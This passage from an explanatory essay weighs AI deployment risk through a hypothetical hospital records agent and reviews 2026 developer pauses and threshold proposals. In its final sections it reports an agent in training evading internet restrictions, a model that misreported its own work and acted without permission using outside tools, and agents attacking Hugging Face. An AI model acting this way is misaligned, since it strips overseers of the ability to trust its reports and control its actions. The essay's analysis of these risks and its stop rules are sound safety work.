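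A flawed proof therefore often has a true conclusion, which is a reason not to assume that a flaw in a safety case means disaster. But mathematicians usually try to prove statements they already have good reason to believe, while a vendor also has a commercial reason to argue that its product is safe.

The Space Shuttle shows how wrong an official estimate can be. After the loss of Challenger in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that NASA's managers estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at about one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to one in 100. By the end of the programme, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 68. If the managers had been right, the chance of two or more losses in that many flights would have been about one in a million. Even someone who was 99% confident in the managers' figure, and gave the engineers' figure the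 other 1%, should have estimated the risk at about one in 9,000 per flight, 11 times the managers' figure.

### Objections to the discount

One objection is that the managers cannot know that the chance of a flaw is 5%. Ord and colleagues suggest starting from the error rates of published papers. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many errors never lead to a retraction, so this is a lower limit on the error rate. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying.

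These rates depend on what counts as a flaw. All three systems that Fonseca and colleagues examined had at least one bug, so 5% would be far too low if any mistake counted. It is plausible only for mistakes serious enough to change the risk substantially. If the managers also count smaller mistakes, they should raise the 5% and lower the 20%.

They can also ask which combinations of values would meet the target, instead of choosing exact ones. If a flaw would make a loss 90% likely, they can accept only a 1% chance of a flaw, but if it would make a loss 9% likely, they can accept about 10%. The chance of a loss given a flaw is usually the hardest number to estimate, but limiting what the agent can reach gives them a reason to believe it is low.

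*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that Challenger's engineers had no large statistical trials either. Risk managers routinely rely on imprecise and disputed expert judgements, because doing nothing also has consequences.

Another objection is that a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. This is correct for an estimate of 50%, but an estimate of one in a billion is so close to zero that nearly any other value is higher.

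The argument for the discount might itself be wrong, so the discount seems to apply to itself too. Ord and colleagues accept this and suppose a 90% chance that people should take safety reports at face value. Their estimate of one in a million then falls to about one in 10 million, which is still 100 times the report's figure. This reply is less useful to the hospital, because the same assumption would reduce its figure from 1.1% to 0.2% and make the agent acceptable.

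There is little reason to doubt the formula so much, though, because it follows from the axioms of probability. The uncertainty is about the numbers that go into it, and this does not lead to an endless series of further additions. If the managers think the chance of a flaw is equally likely to be 1% or 9%, the average is still 5%, so the total is still 1.1%.

Finally, critics worry that the method makes every small risk look large, since nobody can prove, for example, that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause the disaster, and the two risks cancel out. They also note that the correction is usually tiny in absolute terms. An extra one in a million chance doesn't matter for a house fire, but it does for a disaster that would kill a billion people.

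For the hospital, the size of the discount depends on what the agent could do if the safety case were wrong. The safety case for a program that only orders printer paper might be just as carelessly written, but a flaw in that case would hardly threaten the records.

A related worry is "Pascal's mugging", in which someone demands action on a negligible probability by claiming that the disaster would be enormous. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This answers the worry for AI as a whole, but not for every imagined failure of a particular system.

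### Two lines of argument

A second argument can reduce the chance that everything depends on a mistake. In 2008 Giddings and Mangano gave three reasons why the Geneva collider would not create a dangerous black hole:

1. Several physical theories predict that such a black hole would evaporate at once.
2. If it did not evaporate, it would probably keep an electric charge. Black holes from cosmic rays would then have stopped inside the Earth long ago, so the Earth's survival suggests that they are harmless.
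3. If it neither evaporated nor stayed charged, it would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Each argument matters only if the earlier ones fail. Ord and colleagues consider the combination much stronger than any one of them.

The hospital could add an argument based on its disconnected disk to the vendor's argument about the agent. Suppose the yearly risk is at most 0.1% if either argument is sound, and 20% if both are flawed. If the vendor's argument has a 5% chance of a flaw and the disk argument has an independent 10% chance, both are flawed with probability 0.5%, and the total risk is at most about 0.2%. But if half of the flaws in the vendor's argument would also defeat the disk argument, both are flawed with probability 2.75%, and the total is at most about 0.65%.

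Agreement between two arguments can also be misleading. Isaac Newton gave two proofs of the same result in probability, and readers took more than 250 years to notice that one was wrong. In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (2007), Littlewood and Wright showed that a second line of argument can greatly reduce doubt, but that in some cases supportive evidence lowers overall confidence. For example, millions of tests without an alarm are evidence that the agent is safe, but they also make it more likely that the alarm is broken, which weakens the other line of argument if it relies on the same alarm.

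Independence between checkers is hardest to achieve when someone is trying to fool them. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers make the same mistake on a random program, but random programs are not written to exploit weaknesses. Nanoda, an independent checker for Lean, did not have the kernel bug of 28 July. It had a different bug, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both. In another case, according to Lean, nanoda accepted the same false proof as the kernel.

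In *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, Sotala warns that a proof of an AI's friendliness "may simply be wrong", and one commenter recommends several layers of security as a fallback. Another replies that an AI more intelligent than humans would find a single weakness that defeats every layer. The first commenter objects that this reply assumes its conclusion, since layers add some safety unless they all fail together.

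Both have a point, and the choice of layers matters more than their number. A second proof checker reads the same file as the first, so one carefully crafted file may fool both. The agent's commands cannot reach a disk in a safe, but the disk gives little protection against gradual corruption. The hospital needs another safeguard for that, such as a monthly comparison of a random sample of records with the laboratory's original results.

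## Deciding whether to proceed with the remaining risk

With a disconnected backup disk, the hospital's chance of losing records is about 0.2% a year, even after the managers allow for mistakes in the safety case. This is well within their 1% target. But the target only rules out agents that are too risky, so the managers still have to decide whether this one is worth its risk.

### Comparing the agent with the alternatives

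The hospital also faces risks without the agent. Suppose its technicians are so busy that they install security updates late, which gives attackers a 0.5% chance each year of destroying the archive. The agent would install updates promptly and reduce this to 0.1%. The agent's own 0.2% risk brings the total to 0.3%, so refusing the agent looks more dangerous than using it.

This comparison is unfair because the disk would also protect the records from attackers. If the hospital bought only the disk, and it prevented nine losses in ten, the yearly risk would be 0.05%. With both the disk and the agent, it would be 0.21%. The agent therefore adds 0.16 percentage points to the risk of the best alternative. If losing the records would cost £10 million, the added risk costs an average of £16,000 a year, which is worth paying if the agent saves £150,000 a year in technicians' time.

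However, the hospital would get the savings, while much of the harm would fall on patients, whose doctors could no longer look up their allergies or past operations. AI developers are in a similar position when their agents interfere with other companies' computers during training. thezvi would accept some expected interference if the developer could easily pay for the damage and did pay, but not if the damage might be unlimited. No company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, so liability alone gives it too little reason to prevent one. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants safety regulation as well as liability, with careless companies remaining liable even if they have complied with the regulation.

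### What a delay is worth

The managers could also wait. The agent without the disk has a discounted risk of about 1.1% a year. If we assume for now that the managers care only about money, starting it now gains the hospital an average of £150,000 − 1.095% × £10 million = £40,500 in the first year.

Most of the expected loss comes from the 5% chance that the safety case is flawed. Suppose an audit would take three months. If it finds every serious flaw, the hospital will use the agent for the remaining nine months only if the safety case is sound, and the average gain is

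95% × ¾ × (£150,000 − £10,000) = £99,750.

| Decision | Average gain over the year |
|---|---|
| Start now | £40,500 |
| Wait three months and learn nothing | £30,400 |
| Wait for an audit that finds half of all serious flaws | £65,100 |
| Wait for an audit that finds every serious flaw | £99,800 |

If the audit costs nothing, waiting for it is worthwhile here as long as it finds more than about 15% of serious flaws. Delaying without learning anything would only lose money.

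The result depends on the loss being permanent. If staff could reconstruct the records for £50,000, starting now would gain about £149,500, while waiting for even a perfect audit would gain only about £106,800. The managers could then learn about a flaw from the first loss and fix it, whereas with permanent losses they learn about it too late. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses a related distinction, giving priority only to risks that are "instantaneous or irremediable" and meet its other criteria.

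Amodei makes the same point about information in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of later ones. Current models show such behaviour, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

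Delaying advanced AI also means that some people die whom it could have saved. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But the deaths from a one-year delay can outweigh only a small reduction in the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Even if advanced AI would prevent all these deaths from its first day, a one-year delay that lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points would be expected to save more of the people now alive than would die because of it. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay. The calculation doesn't show that a delay would lower the risk by that much, and Amodei warns that going too slowly could raise it by putting the wrong people in charge of the technology.

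### Why people disagree about proceeding

Yampolskiy thinks that making AI safer is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI reach a similar conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its failures, but nobody would be left to learn from a failure of superintelligence, so the safety method would have to work the first time. This argument depends on how severe the failure would be, because there would be much less reason to demand something close to proof if people could survive a failure and correct it.

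Two members of the US Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, went further in September by announcing a bill that would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Under the ban, developers could not proceed even if they later found the proof that Yampolskiy asks for.

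Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* with others, would let developers proceed if they can show quantitatively that the risk is low enough. Their best argument is that society already requires such evidence for nuclear plants, where far fewer lives are at stake. Their position depends on someone being able to produce the evidence. Until someone can, a law that required it would in effect ban the most dangerous systems. Russell might accept that result, because he thinks developers should have to show that their systems are safe.

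Developers mostly want to proceed in steps. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI argues that theory cannot predict every problem, so developers must test systems in the real world and use several safeguards in case one fails. This approach works only if early failures are small, visible and correctable, and resemble the later, more dangerous ones. The attack on Hugging Face partly supports it, because the attack did limited damage and led to stricter controls. But Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, developers will soon be unable to learn from such failures without serious damage.

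Amodei also objects to treating the danger as a fixed probability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that it depends on the choices of developers and governments. In a CNN interview quoted in NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, he said the chance of something going wrong is very low on the right path and could be above 10% on the wrong one. This is a good reason to work on the choices, but people deciding whether to proceed still need to know how likely the right path is. For example, if there is a 70% chance of taking the right path, and the risk is 1% on that path and 25% on the wrong one, the total risk is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 25% = 8.2%.

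Amodei gives three reasons against a pause, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026): authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. If so, his objection is mainly about rivals, and better ways to verify an agreement could answer it. If not, much depends on his belief that safe AI is achievable, and thezvi finds no explanation of why he holds that belief or how he would notice that it was false.

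### Releasing the hospital's agent in stages

The hospital can proceed in steps too, but it has to work out how large each step may be. After 3 million clean test tasks, the rule of three gives a limit of 10⁻⁶ losses per task. The 1% budget then covers

0.01 / 10⁻⁶ = 10,000 tasks a year,

and not the million that the hospital wants to give the agent.

Success in the first stage barely changes this. After 10,000 more clean tasks, the limit is 3/3,010,000, or about 0.997 × 10⁻⁶, which allows 10,033 tasks the following year. If the hospital relied on such experience alone, it would take almost 1,400 years to reach a million tasks a year. If the managers instead started a new 1% budget after each clean stage and ran 100 stages in a year, the chance of a loss that year could be as high as 63%.

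A small first stage is still useful because it can reveal large mistakes. Suppose the tests left out a common kind of task, and the agent actually deletes records once in 1,000 tasks. It would delete records about ten times in the first 10,000 tasks, so the managers would almost certainly find out. These deletions would do little harm only if staff could restore the records, so the backups have to work before the first stage begins. A small stage also limits the harm if the safety case is flawed. If the risk is spread evenly across a year's tasks, a 20% risk over the full year falls to about 0.2% over 10,000 tasks.

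To expand faster, the hospital needs other evidence, such as the staged deletions in its safety case. Each tenfold improvement in the limit on failed restores allows ten times as many tasks:

| Evidence | Limit on permanent losses | Tasks allowed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 million clean test tasks | 10⁻⁶ per task | 10,000 |
| The same, and 30 staged deletions with no failed restore | 10⁻⁷ per task | 100,000 |
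| The same, and 300 staged deletions with no failed restore | 10⁻⁸ per task | 1,000,000 |

The combined limits, which hold with about 90% confidence, use the whole budget. To keep half of it for flaws in the safety case, the managers would have to halve the number of tasks at each stage.

### Rules for widening, holding and stopping

After months of preparation, the managers will want to explain away bad news, so they should write the rules before the first task:

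- They move to the next stage only when they have the evidence for it, an outside engineer has checked that evidence, and no incident remains unexplained.
- They hold the agent at its current stage if it receives a kind of task that the tests did not include, or deletes a record that staff then restore.
- They stop the agent if it tries to use the administrator's password or disable a backup, if a restore fails, or if the monitoring breaks down.
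- They return to the first row of the table if the vendor changes the model or the hospital gives the agent new tools or permissions.

OpenAI has a rule of this kind for its own training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that when monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Those 30 minutes are in addition to the time the alert itself takes.

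Some of the evidence can still apply after an update. The 300 staged deletions tested the backup system, so they still count if the new version deletes records in the same ways as the old one. The 3 million test tasks tested the old model, so they have to be repeated. If the vendor updates the agent every month, the hospital may never get beyond the first stage unless the vendor can run those tests quickly.

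Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a bad version will pass by chance. A version that destroys records once in a million tasks has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 3 million tasks. If the vendor submits 20 equally bad versions, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The hospital should therefore ask how many earlier versions failed, and require longer tests after each failure.

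### What developers decided in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A pause by one careful company may achieve little if a careless one overtakes it. But a developer without a lead is under the most pressure to skip precautions, so the new condition removes the pledge when it would have mattered most.

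OpenAI paused some training in August, after the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyberattack abilities. According to Help Net Security, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release while it strengthened its research systems. It delayed its largest planned run for longer so that it could first use smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough.

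OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, the company says that the pause came at "a real competitive cost" and that it did not know whether other developers followed comparable standards. Infocom reports that TechCrunch asked OpenAI at about that time whether the pause was still in effect. Outsiders could not tell when it would end or what evidence would lead OpenAI to end it.

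The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra had a clearer basis. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the model was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done. She also said it was more likely to continue a task without permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe. Comparing a model with its predecessor is much easier than estimating its absolute risk, but the comparison can't show that the predecessor was safe enough. OpenAI hopes to train later models from the same base, so it will also have to guard against choosing one that passes by luck.

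Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic will wait longer if the improvements are insufficient in January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that no incident caused the delay and that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. These fixes are evidence of effort, but they don't show how many problems remain.

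TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one, and that the company alone decides when its safeguards are ready. In its October filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. TechTrenches accepts that the filing makes the delay itself credible, because a false statement to investors has legal consequences. But the filing cannot show whether the extra weeks made the model safer.

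### Proposals for thresholds and waiting periods

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits that none of them would cross until monitoring had improved. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Sam Altman supported the idea. The limits would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token of a text, alongside other measurements. OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −log *P*, where *P* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If these are natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of about 37%, and 0.70 to about 50%.

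Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Major mathematical results began with a model at about 0.76. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. That is a reason to stop and check before models reach that range, because testers cannot look for an ability that nobody has thought of. The score is also little help in judging how dangerous a model at 0.69 would be.

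According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score does not prove accuracy, and Microsoft's AI chief says that different companies' scores are not directly comparable. Infocom reports that Pachocki accepts that scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing the limit. Pachocki did not set a first limit or a date. OpenAI's statement of 30 November says that the first limit should depend on whether people can monitor the models, because monitoring has become harder as models have grown more capable.

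Amodei's proposals of the same day would let a qualified government agency set the thresholds, but Diario TI notes that he gives no values for them. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successor, except for safety work. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Suppose researchers take an average of 60 days to find a serious flaw, with the same chance of finding it each day. Their chance of finding it would be about 21% within 14 days, 63% within 60 days and 78% within 90 days. The longer wait is therefore much more informative, but even 90 days could be too short if the model hides its flaws from researchers.

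Someone must also have the power to stop a developer that crosses a limit. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft bill would let the US government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bipartisan Frontier Act, introduced in July, also refers to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. Amodei's November principles would instead allow regulators to act against any unacceptable risk.

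If the hospital's safety case were flawed, the agent would have a 20% chance of destroying the archive within a year, which is 20 times the hospital's limit, but only about a 0.06% chance on any given day. A regulator who had to wait until the loss was "imminent" might therefore never be allowed to stop the agent.
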